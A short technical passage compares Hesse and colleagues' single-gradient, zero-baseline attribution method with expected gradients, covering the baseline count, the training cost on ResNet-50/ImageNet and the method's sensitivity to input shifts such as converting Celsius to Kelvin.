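Hesse and colleagues repeated the survival experiment and found that expected gradients needed about 32 baselines per example to predict as well as their single gradient, and did slightly better with more. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they estimated that training with 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as training with their method. However, their method is not invariant to shifts in the inputs. Its baseline is always zero, and a network without biases cannot compensate for a shift, so converting a temperature input from Celsius to Kelvin can change both the trained model and its scores.
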